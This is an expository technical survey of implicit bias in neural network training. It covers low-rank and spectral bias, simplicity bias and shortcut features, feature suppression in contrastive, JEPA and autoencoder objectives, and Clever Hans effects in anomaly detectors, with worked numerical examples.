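In matrix completion, a model sees some entries of a table and predicts the rest, such as viewers' ratings of films they haven't seen. Any matrix is a sum of simple patterns, each with a strength called a singular value, and its rank is the number of patterns with nonzero strength. Gunasekar and colleagues wrote the unknown matrix as a product of two factors, which makes it a two-layer network without nonlinear activations. With small steps and a start near zero, gradient descent on the factors tended to find a matrix with a small nuclear norm, the sum of the singular values. They conjectured that it always finds the matrix with the smallest nuclear norm that fits the data, and proved this for measurements whose matrices commute.

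In *Implicit Regularization in Deep Matrix Factorization*, Arora, Hu and colleagues (2019) varied the number of factors, N. They showed that a singular value σ, which is the strength of one pattern in the matrix, changes at a speed proportional to σ^(2−2/N) times the loss's pull on that pattern. Suppose the loss pulls equally on two patterns with strengths of 0.1 and 0.01. With one factor, both grow at the same speed. With two factors, the stronger grows 10 times as fast as the weaker, and with three, about 22 times as fast, so the stronger pattern can fit the known entries before the weaker one has grown much. In experiments on 100 × 100 matrices with few known entries, deeper factorisations ended at a lower effective rank, a smooth version of rank, but at a higher nuclear norm than they needed to fit those entries. The completion tasks and the loss stayed the same as the depth changed,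 so this is evidence about architecture.

Nonlinear networks also learn some functions earlier than others. In *On the Spectral Bias of Neural Networks*, Rahaman, Baratin and colleagues (2018) trained a six-layer network to reproduce a sum of ten sine waves, with 5, 10 and so on up to 50 cycles between 0 and 1. The network fitted the slow waves first, even when the fastest wave had ten times the amplitude of the slowest. *The Convergence Rate of Neural Networks for Learned Functions of Different Frequencies* (2019) analyses shallow, very wide networks and derives a learning time that grows as the square of the frequency, so a wave with 50 cycles would take about 100 times as long to learn as one with 5.

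*On understanding and overcoming spectral biases of deep neural network learning methods* (2025) reports that researchers have found this order not only with ordinary gradient descent but also with L-BFGS and other quasi-Newton methods, which use estimates of the loss's curvature to choose their steps. The architecture also matters, since a two-layer network without constant offsets in its units cannot even represent certain low-frequency functions.

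In these results, frequency describes how quickly the output changes as the input changes. It doesn't describe how fine the detail in an image is. A classifier that adds up the brightness of the pixels along a fine grating is a linear function of the image, so it changes slowly with the input although the grating is a high-frequency pattern. Frequency bias therefore doesn't stop a network from using pixel noise. (The anomaly detectors that Kauffmann and colleagues examined have a different problem, the lack of a filter for high frequencies in the image.)

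### Networks that use only the simplest feature

These theorems describe the solution that training reaches, but they don't establish that a large network will ignore features it could easily have learned. Shah, Tamuly and colleagues (2020) tested this with artificial data in *The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks*. Each example had 50 features, each of which predicted the label perfectly. In one feature, a single threshold separated the two classes. In each of the other 49, the classes alternated in five bands, or slabs, so separating them took four linear pieces.

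To measure how much the networks relied on each kind of feature, the group shuffled some features across examples. Shuffling the simple feature reduced the AUC, a measure of how well the scores separate the classes, to 0.5, the level of guessing. Shuffling all 49 complex features left it at 1.0. Fully connected, convolutional and recurrent networks all behaved this way, and so did a network with 2,000 hidden units when there were 249 complex features. Once the group removed the simple feature, networks trained on the same number of examples learned the complex ones and reached 100% accuracy, so they had enough data and capacity to use them.

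Shah and colleagues found the same with images that joined a handwritten 0 or 1 to a photograph of a car or a truck. Four standard image networks relied entirely on the digit, although one of them, GoogLeNet, could classify the photographs without the digits with 95.4% accuracy. In another experiment, the simple feature could predict only 95% of the labels, while each complex feature, now with seven slabs, could predict all of them. The networks still relied on the simple feature and got about 5% of new examples wrong, even after a search over learning rate, batch size, momentum and weight decay.

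The group also proved a version of the result for a network with one hidden layer and d inputs, including one simple input and one with three slabs. After a few steps of gradient descent, the weights on the simple input are roughly √d times as large as those on the slab input. In the slab input, one class lies in the middle and the other on both sides, so both classes have the same average. The first steps respond mainly to differences in averages, so they barely change the weights on the slab input.

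A classifier that used all the features would have a much larger margin than the one Shah and colleagues' network learns. This is compatible with Soudry and colleagues' theorem, which covers linear models after very long training. Shah and colleagues prove their result for a nonlinear network after a few steps on the hinge loss. Once an example is far enough from the boundary, its hinge loss is exactly zero, so it no longer gives training a reason to increase the margin.

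In these experiments the data contained every feature and the loss allowed the network to use any of them, so the preference must come from the networks and their training. Yet it hardly varied across the architectures and optimisers the group tried. When different architectures agree, the learning machine may therefore still be responsible, because ordinary networks may share a bias that swapping one for another wouldn't remove. Less ordinary changes, such as the new activation function in *Do We Always Need the Simplicity Bias?*, can affect the bias. Its strength may also differ between common architectures. *Sometimes less is more* (2026) describes work in which Transformers, the architecture behind current language models, had a simplicity bias so extreme that researchers could construct noisy data sets the Transformers failed to learn from.

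### Predictive features and available features

*On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning* (Hermann, Mobahi and colleagues, 2023) distinguishes a feature's predictivity (how reliably it indicates the label) from its availability (how easily a network can extract it). The researchers generated inputs of 100 numbers from two hidden features, a core feature and a shortcut. The core feature alone gave the right label 90% of the time. The shortcut was no more predictive, but they made it more available by amplifying its contribution to the input.

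Because the two features were correlated, even a statistically optimal classifier would rely on the shortcut to some extent. Hermann and colleagues therefore defined shortcut bias as the network's reliance on the shortcut minus the optimal classifier's, on a scale from −1 to 1. When the shortcut was amplified enough, networks relied on it more than on the core feature, even though the shortcut was less predictive. In one illustrated case, the bias was 0.53. Changing only the architecture also affected the bias. Deeper networks had a larger bias on a fixed data set with a shortcut that was 85% predictive and 64 times as large as the core feature. Replacing linear units with ReLU or tanh units, two common nonlinear activations, also increased the bias.

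The group derived an approximate rule that very wide ReLU networks with one hidden layer are more sensitive to the feature with the larger product aμ. Here a is the feature's scale, and μ is the distance of each class's mean from zero, measured in standard deviations. A predictivity of 90% corresponds to μ ≈ 1.28 and 85% to μ ≈ 1.04, so the network is more sensitive to the less predictive feature once its scale exceeds about 1.24 times that of the other.

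In images, a feature's availability can depend on its size. Hermann and colleagues trained ResNet-18, a standard image network, on pictures of a circle and a square whose colours indicated the class. The network relied too much on the circle when the circle was larger, even if the circle's colour predicted the class less well than the square's. The researchers also used photographs of birds against land or water, where they kept the bird 99% predictive and made the background more predictive. Accuracy on birds with the wrong background then fell much further than it would for an optimal classifier, and it rose again when they shrank the background or removed its colour.

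Linear models had little shortcut bias in these tests, whereas the larger input dominated the linear model in the worked case. The difference comes from the amount of data. The 3,200 noisy training examples have a single best linear fit, and doubling a feature's scale halves its weight in that fit, so its contribution stays the same. The single equation in the worked case has many solutions, and gradient descent from zero finds one that favours the larger input. Hermann and colleagues also prove that wide linear networks are unbiased, but in a limited sense. The predictor in their theorem still multiplies each feature by the square of its scale, as in the worked case. It counts as unbiased because their sensitivity test can only multiply its whole output by a constant.

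### What "simple" means

"Simple" has so far meant small weights, low rank, low frequency or few linear pieces, but these meanings can conflict. *Implicit Regularization in Deep Learning May Not Be Explainable by Norms* (Razin and Cohen, 2020) shows this with a two-by-two table whose top row is (w, 1) and bottom row is (1, 0), where the model has to fill in w. Setting w = 0 gives the smallest nuclear norm, 2, but also the highest effective rank, 2. With w = 10, the nuclear norm rises to about 10.2, while the effective rank falls to about 1.06 because one pattern accounts for almost the whole table.

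Razin and Cohen proved that gradient descent with very small steps on a product of two or more factors can make the norm grow without limit. In their two-by-two table, the determinant is the product of the diagonal entries minus the product of the other two, and its sign never changes during this training. If it starts positive, which happens half the time under common random starts, the top-left entry, w, times the bottom-right entry must stay larger than the product of the other two. That product approaches 1 while the bottom-right entry approaches 0, so w grows without limit. This refutes the idea that training always minimises some norm. They add that implicit regularisation comes from the combination of an optimiser and a model, not from the optimiser alone.

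A fifth meaning of simplicity is having a short description. The rule "positive if the whole part of 1,000x is even" fits on one line, but between 0 and 1 it has a high frequency and needs about a thousand linear pieces. Parity, the rule "positive if the number of ones among k bits is odd", also has a short description. *Sometimes less is more* cites a proof by Shoshani and Shamir that networks with one hidden layer fail to learn fixed parities, with guarantees of failure that strengthen exponentially in k.

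A prediction that a model will pick "the simplest feature" is therefore incomplete without a measure of simplicity. Lettering that always appears in the same corner of a scan is simple by most measures, since a fixed weighted sum of pixels can detect it. If the lettering's position varies, such a sum no longer works, though the feature's description is hardly longer. Morwani, Batra and colleagues (2023), in *Simplicity Bias in 1-Hidden Layer Neural Networks*, explain that earlier experiments used partly artificial images because "feature" had no general, rigorous definition, and they supply one for networks with one hidden layer. *Deciphering Shortcut Learning from an Evolutionary Game Theory Perspective* (2026) notes that researchers still have no unified formal definition of a shortcut feature.

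### Why the same bias helps

Many researchers credit these preferences with the success of neural networks. A network with more weights than training examples can fit the examples in countless ways, most of which would fail on new data. The survey *On the Implicit Bias in Deep-Learning Algorithms* (2022) explains that the maximum-margin theorem helps account for this success because known bounds guarantee good performance for classifiers with a large margin. Similarly, if the true matrix has low rank, a tendency towards low rank fills in the missing entries correctly. In Arora and colleagues' experiments, deeper factorisations did this better when few entries were known. When Rahaman and colleagues added high-frequency noise to the targets for handwritten digits, the network fitted the true pattern before the noise.

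Simplicity bias is useful when the intended rule is the simplest one that fits, and harmful when a spurious rule is simpler. It can also do harm when there is no obvious shortcut. *Simplicity Bias Leads to Amplified Performance Disparities* (2022) reports worse results for some groups than for others on balanced data, only because those groups were more complex for the model. Lower-frequency functions are not always better, either. *Spectral Bias in Practice* (Fridovich-Keil, Gontijo-Lopes and Roelofs, 2021) found that changes which improved accuracy on CIFAR-10 tended to produce functions with higher frequencies overall, but lower ones near the examples of each class.

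More data can change which feature a network uses. Marty, Elmoznino and colleagues (2026), in *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias*, treat learning as compression, which minimises the combined length of the rule and the corrections for its errors. A rule that is right 95% of the time needs about 0.29 bits of correction per example. If a perfect rule takes 1,000 more bits to describe, it gives the shorter total after roughly 3,500 examples. Marty and colleagues report that networks on a partly artificial benchmark moved from simple shortcuts to complex features in the same order as an optimal compressor.

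This limits the claim by Kauffmann and colleagues that the learning machine misses the right features even when data are plentiful. Extra data can eventually make a network stop relying on a shortcut if they contain exceptions to it. When the shortcut has no exceptions, as in Shah and colleagues' main experiments, more examples of the same kind do not penalise the network for relying on it.

### What changes without labels

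Most of these arguments need a fixed target for each example, which a contrastive loss doesn't have. Soudry and colleagues' proof depends on weights growing forever because larger outputs keep lowering the loss. An encoder trained with InfoNCE normalises its outputs to unit length, so scaling up the last layer changes nothing. The worked case doesn't carry over directly either, because a linear encoder that starts at exactly zero under the spectral contrastive loss has zero gradient and never learns. Training therefore needs a nonzero start, which can itself influence the result. Minimum-norm theorems for contrastive losses exist, but they need separate proofs.

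Once a classifier can predict every label confidently from a simple feature, using a second feature can barely lower its loss. A second feature may still lower a contrastive encoder's loss, as keeping both hue and orientation did in the coloured arrows example. An encoder with enough output dimensions might therefore not show the complete neglect that Shah and colleagues observed, or might show it for a different reason.

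Availability is also harder to study in an autoencoder. When Hermann and colleagues enlarged the circle, the classifier's loss still depended only on the predicted and true labels, so the larger circle did not count for more. In an autoencoder's summed pixel error, a circle with four times the area can count four times as much. The autoencoder might then represent the circle and neglect the square because of the objective alone. To attribute the neglect to the architecture or the optimiser, an experimenter would have to weight the pixels so that both shapes count equally, and then check whether the autoencoder still neglects the square.

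## What gradient descent selects under unsupervised losses

In contrastive learning, gradient descent can discard a feature that the loss would let the encoder keep. *Which Features are Learnt by Contrastive Learning?* (Xue, Joshi and colleagues, 2023) analyses how this happens in a linear encoder and concludes that the simplicity bias of gradient descent is a key factor in feature suppression. One of the paper's two theorems on the subject fits this conclusion well, but the other depends on the objective and the data.

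### Equal losses and unequal norms

Suppose each picture shows a dog or a cat, which is the class, and the animal is either fluffy or not, which is the subclass. Each picture also has one irrelevant feature, such as a background of grass or forest. In Xue and colleagues' model, a picture is

x = yφ₁v₁ + sφ₂v₂ + ρφₖvₖ + ξ,

where y is the class, s the subclass and ρ the state of the irrelevant feature, each equal to 1 or −1. The vectors v₁, v₂, … are perpendicular and have length 1, and the constants φ₁, φ₂, … set the strength of each feature. The index k selects one of the irrelevant features, numbered 3 to K, for each picture, and ξ is noise along a random direction. All combinations are equally common, so the background gives no information about the animal. The augmentation redraws the noise and leaves every feature alone.

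The encoder computes f(x) = Wx + b and has p outputs. Its loss is the spectral contrastive loss,

L = −2 E[f(x)·f(x⁺)] + E[(f(x)·f(x⁻))²],

where x and x⁺ are copies of the same picture and x⁻ is a copy of any picture in the training set.

Theorem 5.1 covers encoders with at most K outputs. It uses the list

1, φ₁², φ₂², φ₃²/(K−2), …, φ_K²/(K−2).

The first entry, 1, corresponds to the constant b, and the other entries are the variances of the features. The variance of an irrelevant feature is divided by K−2 because the feature appears in only one picture out of K−2. If the class variance φ₁² is not among the p largest entries and the inputs have enough dimensions, then with high probability some global minimiser of the loss keeps the class feature, but the minimum-norm minimiser gives it zero weight.

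For example, let K = 4 and p = 4, with φ₁ = 0.8, φ₂ = 1 and φ₃ = 1.3. The entries are 1 for the constant, 0.64 for the class, 1 for the subclass, 0.845 for the first background feature and φ₄²/2 for the second. If φ₄ = 1.0, the last entry is 0.5, so the class is among the four largest and the minimum-norm encoder keeps it. If φ₄ = 1.3, the last entry is 0.845, so the class is now fifth and the encoder loses it. The encoder loses the class once φ₄ exceeds √1.28, or about 1.13, where the second background feature has the same variance as the class.

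The appendix explains why variance matters. At a global minimum with the smallest norm, the encoder rescales every direction it keeps to a variance of 1, and a direction with a small variance needs a large weight to get there. Leaving aside the small contribution of the noise, the squared weight is 1 divided by the direction's entry in the list:

| Direction | Squared weight at φ₄ = 1.0 | Squared weight at φ₄ = 1.3 |
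|---|---|---|
| Constant | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Subclass | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Class | 1.56 | 1.56 |
| First background feature | 1.18 | 1.18 |
| Second background feature | 2.00 | 1.18 |

With four outputs, the minimum-norm encoder keeps the four directions that add the least to its norm. At φ₄ = 1.0, these include the class, and their contributions total 4.75, compared with 5.18 if the second background feature replaced the class. At φ₄ = 1.3, the four directions leave out the class and total 4.37. A "simple" feature in this theorem therefore has a large variance, much like the amplified shortcuts of Hermann and colleagues.

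### What the width, the loss and the norm each contribute

In the setting of Xue and colleagues' appendix, every direction the encoder keeps lowers the loss by exactly 1, whatever its variance. Any choice of four directions therefore gives a loss of −4, so the loss can't be what makes the encoder keep the class at φ₄ = 1.0 and drop it at φ₄ = 1.3.

The encoder can't keep all five directions with only four outputs, but in this example it doesn't have to lose a feature. It could drop the constant and keep the class, the subclass and both background features, again with a loss of −4. Its squared norm at φ₄ = 1.3 would then be 4.93, which is above the minimum, so the minimum-norm encoder is a different one. With three outputs, the width alone would make the encoder lose at least one feature or a combination of features. With five, all the directions fit, and the minimum-norm encoder keeps the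 class.

So the norm determines which direction the encoder drops, and the norm depends on how the encoder is built. If a designer adds a fixed first layer that doubles the class coordinate, the encoder can still compute the same functions, and the data and loss stay the same. But the class entry rises from 0.64 to 2.56, its squared weight falls to 0.39, and the minimum-norm encoder now keeps the class at φ₄ = 1.3.

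The preference for a small norm also helps. With a finite training set, the altered copies of a picture still share a little noise, and the appendix implies that an encoder could reach −4 by keeping four directions of this noise and no features. These directions have so little variance that keeping them would require enormous weights, so the minimum-norm encoder leaves them out.

Xue and colleagues conjecture, but do not prove, that gradient descent reaches the minimum-norm solution for contrastive losses. Their loss is equivalent to matrix factorisation, and they note that researchers still disagree about whether gradient descent favours a small norm or a low rank in that setting.

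Their evidence is a simulation in which they trained a linear encoder by gradient descent on inputs with 2,000 dimensions, using as many outputs as features, with φ₁ = 0.8 and φ₂ = 1 as in the worked example. They then increased the strength of one irrelevant feature and averaged the results of 10 runs. The encoder's weight on the class feature dropped when the irrelevant feature's variance passed the class feature's, as the theorem predicts for the minimum-norm solution. When the two variances were equal, the results diverged, which they take as a sign that gradient descent can find either kind of minimiser.

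The simulation varies the data but always uses gradient descent, so it can't show on its own that the optimiser is responsible for the missing class feature. That conclusion also depends on the theorem, which establishes that encoders with the feature reach the same loss as those without it. Xue and colleagues recount an earlier explanation by Li and colleagues, who found local minima of InfoNCE that suppress features and so attributed the problem to a failure to minimise the loss. In the linear example, however, an encoder can minimise the loss perfectly and still lack the class feature.

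The group found a related effect with a supervised version of the loss, which pulls together all pictures of the same class. Some global minimisers still separate fluffy dogs from other dogs on new pictures, but the minimum-norm minimiser doesn't. In a simulation with three outputs, gradient descent separated all four combinations of class and subclass within 45 passes through the training data, then later merged the subclasses again. The group proved that gradient descent learns the subclass early if the subclass's feature has a large enough average value, but it observed the later merging without proving it.

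Part of the conjecture follows for this supervised loss, as it did for the single equation with two weights, because the equally good encoders differ only in directions absent from the training inputs. If gradient descent starts from small weights and reaches a global minimum, it must end close to the one with the smallest norm. This argument doesn't settle the unsupervised case, where the equally good encoders use different features of the training data.

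### When augmentation decides

Adding outputs to the encoder doesn't always prevent feature suppression. In Theorem 5.4, Xue and colleagues assume so many irrelevant features that every training picture almost certainly has one that no other training picture has. They also assume an imperfect augmentation, which makes small random changes to the class and subclass but leaves the irrelevant features intact. Under these assumptions, the minimum-norm encoder gives the class no weight, however many outputs the encoder has.

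An encoder can match two copies of a picture perfectly by the picture's unique background. The class feature differs slightly between the copies, so using it would make the match worse. The theorem holds for any nonzero amount of random change.

Theorem 5.4 is about the minimum-norm encoder, but its proof implies that every global minimiser drops the class. The proof assumes at least as many outputs as training pictures. All global minimisers then satisfy one equation, which fixes how the encoder responds to every direction in the training data and sets its response to the class direction to zero. The suppression therefore comes from the augmentation and the data, not from minimising the norm, so it is not evidence for the narrow claim about inductive bias.

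Even in the smaller example with five directions, the tie between features depends on the augmentation changing none of them. Suppose it adds random changes with a variance of 0.01 to the class direction, and training uses unlimited altered copies. The class direction then has a total variance of 0.65, of which two copies share 0.64. Keeping the class lowers the loss by (0.64/0.65)², or about 0.97, while keeping any other direction lowers it by 1. At φ₄ = 1.0, where the norm favoured the class, the encoder at the global minimum now keeps the weak second background feature instead.

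Gradient descent could take a long time to reach that solution. When the weights start small, the encoder's response to the class grows faster than its response to the weak background feature, because the class has more variance, and the class fills the last free output. The response to the background feature then grows about 65 times more slowly than at the start. If training stops before gradient descent reaches that solution, the encoder still represents the class. In this example, the optimiser's bias towards high-variance features preserves the intended feature despite a flaw in the objective.

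### Why high-variance features come first

The speeds in the last example follow from an analysis of training over time. Simon, Knutins and colleagues (2023), in *On the Stepwise Nature of Self-Supervised Learning*, solved the training of a linear encoder under a simplified Barlow Twins loss,

L = ‖WΓWᵀ − I‖².

Here Γ is the cross-correlation matrix of the two copies and I is the identity matrix. Each eigenvector of Γ is a direction in the input, and its eigenvalue γ measures how much variance the two copies share along that direction. γ can be large for a feature that stays readable after cropping, such as lettering across a whole scan, and is near zero for a feature that the augmentation scrambles.

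If there is no noise, this loss differs from the spectral contrastive loss only by the constant p, so both have the same gradient. Simon and colleagues' results therefore bear on Xue and colleagues' conjecture. They prove that the encoders that use the directions with the largest eigenvalues are exactly the minimum-norm solutions with zero loss. They also derive that gradient descent, if it starts from small enough random weights, ends at one of these solutions. They describe this derivation as informal and expect that someone can turn it into a proof. (It assumes that the eigenvalues all differ, so the ties in the worked example would need slightly different numbers.)

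While the weights are small, the weight on a direction grows like e^(4γt), where t is the learning rate multiplied by the number of steps. Let s₀ be the starting weight. The direction contributes almost nothing to the output until about the time

τ = −log(γs₀²) / (8γ),

and then quickly reaches its full strength, a variance of 1. The starting weight matters only through a logarithm, whereas γ divides the whole expression.

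For example, an encoder with two outputs and starting weights of 0.001 learns a direction with eigenvalue 1 at τ ≈ 1.7 and a direction with eigenvalue 0.1 at τ ≈ 20.1. In between, the loss stays close to 1, half its starting value of 2, and a developer could mistake this plateau for the end of training. At t = 5, the first direction has essentially its full variance of 1 in the output, while the second has about 0.000005. The similarity of two inputs then depends almost entirely on the first direction, although continued training would give both directions equal influence. Without noise in the output, a downstream classifier could amplify the second direction, but in practice even slight noise would probably obscure it.

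If the encoder has only one output, the two directions share it in proportions that depend on their eigenvalues and starting weights. Suppose a background feature has an eigenvalue of 0.845, the class has an eigenvalue of 0.64, and both weights start at 0.001. Gradient descent reaches zero loss with 97.5% of the output's variance coming from the background and 2.5% from the class. The class has this small share because its weight grows a little before the output's total variance reaches 1 and training stops. Its share rises to about 20% if both weights start at 0.1, and to about 79% if the class weight starts at 0.01 and the background weight at 0.001.

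All three encoders have the same data, objective, architecture and loss, and differ only in their starting weights. They show that the conjecture depends on those weights. Gradient descent approaches the minimum-norm solution when the weights start very small and roughly equal in the two directions, but a larger or uneven start can lead to a different feature.

Simon and colleagues first checked their formulas on 500 photographs from CIFAR-10. They took two random crops of each and trained a linear encoder with 10 outputs, starting from very small weights. The loss fell by about 1 each time the encoder learned a new direction, at close to the predicted times. They then trained the image network ResNet-50 with Barlow Twins, SimCLR and VICReg (another method that matches altered copies). With small starting weights and a small learning rate, the outputs again gained one dimension at a time.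 With standard settings the steps were less distinct, and the networks trained with Barlow Twins and VICReg may have gained several dimensions at once. The group did not immediately see the steps with BYOL, which trains without negatives.

The theory also covers infinitely wide networks, which behave like linear models on a fixed set of features. The architecture determines those features through the kernel, a function computed from the untrained network that measures how similar two inputs are. A pattern that has a small eigenvalue in a linear model may have a large one in a convolutional network, and gradient descent would then learn it earlier. So the order of learning depends on the data, the augmentation and the architecture.

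For real networks, the theory predicts the stepwise pattern better than it predicts which features they learn. Predictions from the kernel at the start of training agreed poorly with the ResNets. When the kernel was measured after training, the predicted outputs covered a little over half of the space that the real outputs spanned, which is well above chance. But this kernel already contains the effects of training, so a developer can't use it to tell beforehand whether a network will learn features of the lungs or of the lettering.

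### Dimensional collapse

If training leaves many directions unlearned, the encoder's outputs lie in a subspace with fewer dimensions than the output space. *Understanding Dimensional Collapse in Contrastive Self-supervised Learning* (2021) calls this dimensional collapse. It can still happen in contrastive learning, even though negatives stop the encoder from giving every input the same vector.

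The paper identifies two causes of collapse. One is strong augmentation along certain feature dimensions, which is part of the objective. In Simon and colleagues' linear model, a direction along which the two augmented copies of an input tend to have opposite values has a negative eigenvalue, and gradient descent shrinks its weight to zero. The other cause is implicit regularisation towards low-rank solutions, as in the deep matrix factorisations of Arora and colleagues. A collapsed encoder therefore does not by itself show that the optimiser was responsible. To find out which cause was at work, an experimenter would have to weaken the augmentation, or change the network's depth while keeping the augmentation fixed.

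Many methods put a small extra network, called a projector, on top of the encoder during training and compute the loss from the projector's outputs. Users normally discard the projector afterwards and use the encoder's outputs. *A Cookbook of Self-Supervised Learning* (2023) reports that methods collapse to different degrees after the projector, while the representations before it show no such collapse. A theorem about the outputs that enter the loss may therefore overstate the collapse in the representations people use. Simon and colleagues acknowledge this limitation of their theory. In their experiments, though, the hidden representations gained dimensions at the same time as the final outputs, so the two are at least connected.

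The *Cookbook* also describes work in which the degree of collapse predicted downstream performance well, which is useful when there are no labels. But these measures count dimensions, and a Clever Hans effect depends on what the dimensions encode. An encoder could have high rank while using all its dimensions for lettering, scanner settings and patient position, and none for the lungs. Conversely, a single dimension would be enough for a user whose only task matched it.

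### Reconstruction and prediction

Autoencoders also learn high-variance directions first, but their loss depends on which directions they keep. A linear autoencoder that compresses an input to one number can keep either the background feature, with a variance of 0.845, or the class, with a variance of 0.64. The remaining squared error is 0.64 if it keeps the background and 0.845 if it keeps the class. The objective alone therefore rules out the class, whereas the spectral contrastive loss was the same for both features.

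If the code has room for both directions, the objective excludes neither, and the optimiser affects only the order in which they are learned. In a linear autoencoder that uses the same weights to compress and reconstruct, a direction with variance 0.1 takes ten times as long as one with variance 1 to reach half its final strength, if both start from equal small weights. Once the higher-variance direction is learned, the autoencoder reproduces about 91% of their combined variance. Its reconstructions may then look finished while still missing whatever the other direction represents, such as a small tumour.

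*Learning by Reconstruction Produces Uninformative Features For Perception* (2024) found this order in a deep autoencoder trained on photographs. The autoencoder first learned the image components that explain most of the pixel variance and, if training ran long enough, learned those that explain little of it last. In a separate test on TinyImageNet, a set of small labelled photographs, classifiers received only one group of components at a time. The low-variance components remained informative about what the images showed, and the paper identifies them as more useful for perception. This would explain why an autoencoder's features can keep improving for classification long after its reconstructions look good.

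The result covers one way reconstruction can lead to wrong reasons, but the paper's proposed remedy concerns the objective. Many reconstruction methods corrupt the input, for example by hiding parts of it, and train the model to restore the original. According to the paper, the choice of corruption mostly determines whether such a model learns features useful for perception.

A joint embedding predictive architecture, or JEPA, avoids predicting pixels by learning representations of two related inputs that predict each other, whereas a masked autoencoder, or MAE, reconstructs hidden parts of the input. *How JEPA Avoids Noisy Features* (Littwin, Saremi and colleagues, 2024) compares the two in deep linear models, in a simplified setting where both learn similar representations. It finds that JEPA is biased towards features with a high regression coefficient, which measures how strongly a feature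 in one input predicts its counterpart in the other.

A feature with high variance can have a low regression coefficient. Suppose a flickering background has a variance of 4 and a covariance of 1 with its counterpart, while a faint outline has a variance of 0.5 and a covariance of 0.45. The background has eight times the variance, but its coefficient is only 1/4 = 0.25, compared with 0.45/0.5 = 0.9 for the outline. A model that learned features in order of variance would start with the background, while one that learned them in order of regression coefficient would start with the outline.

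In Littwin and colleagues' setting, the MAE objective is mostly insensitive to this coefficient, so the comparison between JEPA and MAE shows an effect of the objective. *How JEPA Avoids Noisy Features* explains that JEPA's preference also depends on the encoder's depth and is much weaker when the encoder is shallow. As long as no layer is too narrow, extra linear layers change the path that gradient descent takes without changing which functions the encoder can compute. The effect of depth is therefore closer to the evidence needed for the narrow claim than the comparison between objectives is, although it concerns a preference during training in a linear model and doesn't measure wrong answers on a task.

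*Implicit Greedy Rank Learning in Autoencoders via Overparameterized Linear Networks* (2021) shows that a linear sub-network in an autoencoder leads it to greedily learn low-rank codes. Here too, layers that don't expand what the model can express may change what it learns.

JEPA's bias towards predictable features helps it avoid noise that one input doesn't predict in the other. It doesn't help with lettering that appears unchanged in both, because the lettering in one predicts the lettering in the other almost perfectly. Training on the same objective can therefore discourage one kind of irrelevant feature and favour another, so "noise" is too broad a word for both.

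### Nonlinear networks and newer objectives

Most of the exact results above are for linear encoders. For nonlinear encoders, the evidence comes from experiments and from theories that simplify the network or describe only its outputs. Simon and colleagues found that ResNets gained dimensions in steps even far outside the conditions of their theory, and they take this as a sign that the steps could be derived from weaker assumptions.

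More recent work studies isotropic regularisers, penalty terms that push an encoder's vectors to spread equally in all directions. *Understanding Feature Learning Dynamics in Isotropic Regularizers via BHEP Statistics* uses a simplified stand-in for such a regulariser to derive exact equations for how the representation's eigenvalues change during training. The eigenvalues first grow explosively and then shrink towards a stable value. When the strongest features reach their limit early, they remove much of the force that drives the others to grow.

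By contrast, in the two-output example with the simplified Barlow Twins loss, the second direction was learned late only because its own eigenvalue was small, so removing the first direction would not have sped it up. Under the isotropic regularisers, removing an early feature should speed up the later ones. If the early feature is an artefact, cropping it out of the scans might then help the encoder learn the lungs sooner, even when the encoder has enough outputs for both. The paper finds that training eventually converges stably, so the early features delay the others but don't necessarily exclude them.

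Changing the objective can also reduce the number of solutions available to the optimiser. *LeJEPA* (2025) criticises the safeguards that current methods use to prevent collapse, such as negatives or a second "teacher" network that supplies the targets. It argues that many of them are under-specified, meaning that an encoder can fully satisfy the criterion while its vectors are still degenerate, and that they are sensitive to the data, the architecture and the training settings. A stricter objective would rule out more of the degenerate encoders. But equal spread constrains the shape of the outputs, and the hue and orientation encoders in the earlier coloured-arrow example both met it perfectly.

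## How the fixed structure of anomaly detectors creates wrong reasons

Some anomaly detectors have no weights for gradient descent to adjust, yet they can give right answers for the wrong reasons. *The Clever Hans Effect in Anomaly Detection* (Kauffmann, Ruff and colleagues, 2020) attributes this to the detectors' structure, the form of the computation that turns an image into a score. For supervised learning, by contrast, it considers spurious correlations in the data the main cause.

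The group tested three detectors on two collections of images. MNIST-C contains handwritten digits with 15 kinds of corruption, such as stripes or blur. MVTec contains photographs of 15 industrial products and materials, with a record of which pixels belong to each defect. To find which pixels produced a score, the group used layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP), which passes the score backwards through a network and gives each pixel a share. These shares form a relevance map. LRP needs a network, so the group first rewrote each detector as one, with layers that extract features, compute distances and pool them.

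### The density model

A kernel density estimator, or KDE, places a small bell curve around every training image and adds up the curves. Images in low-density regions get high outlier scores. Up to a constant factor and an added constant, the score is

o(x) = −(1/γ) log Σⱼ exp(−γ‖x − xⱼ‖²),

where x₁, …, x_N are the training images and a larger γ means narrower curves. This is a smoothed minimum of squared distances, as in D2Neighbors, the nearest-neighbour detector from the later audit by Kauffmann and colleagues.

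In high dimensions, distances tend to become almost indistinguishable, which *CFOF* (2019) calls distance concentration. Kauffmann and colleagues use this to simplify the score. Let dⱼ = ‖x − xⱼ‖², and let d̄ be the average of these distances. Taking d̄ out of the sum gives

o(x) = d̄ − (1/γ) log Σⱼ exp(−γ(dⱼ − d̄)).

When t is small, exp(t) ≈ 1 + t, so the sum is approximately N − γ Σⱼ(dⱼ − d̄). Deviations from an average add up to zero, which leaves N, and therefore

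o(x) ≈ d̄ − (log N)/γ.

The average squared distance also splits into two parts,

d̄ = ‖x − μ‖² + (1/N) Σⱼ ‖xⱼ − μ‖²,

where μ is the mean of the training images. Only the first part depends on x, so the KDE ranks images by their squared distance from the average training image. A normal piece of wood differs from that average all along its grain. In a relevance map for a piece with small perforations, the grain outweighed the perforations.

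The approximation requires γ(dⱼ − d̄) to be small, a stronger condition than the distances being relatively similar. For images of 10,000 pixels with independent noise of variance 0.04, the squared distances from one image to the others average about 800, with a standard deviation of about 10. Kauffmann and colleagues chose the kernel's scale by maximising the likelihood of held-out normal images, which here would make γ about 6. The size of γ(dⱼ − d̄) is then typically about 60, so the nearest training images supply almost the entire sum. *Breaking the curse of dimensionality with Isolation Kernel* (2021) also notes that many real data sets have a low intrinsic dimension, which weakens concentration. The score may therefore be closer to a nearest-neighbour distance than to a distance from the mean. The criticism still holds, because either distance adds up differences over every pixel, relevant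 or not.

### Autoencoders and unconstrained reconstructions

An autoencoder's outlier score is o(x) = ‖x − r(x)‖², where r(x) is its reconstruction of x. Training brings r(x) close to x for normal images but does little to constrain it for other images. For an unusual image, r(x) may lie far from the training data, and the difference x − r(x) then doesn't show how the image departs from normal. One MVTec photograph showed a bottle from above with a large contamination at its centre. The autoencoder reconstructed the contamination more easily than some harmless details near the rim, so the score came mainly from those details.

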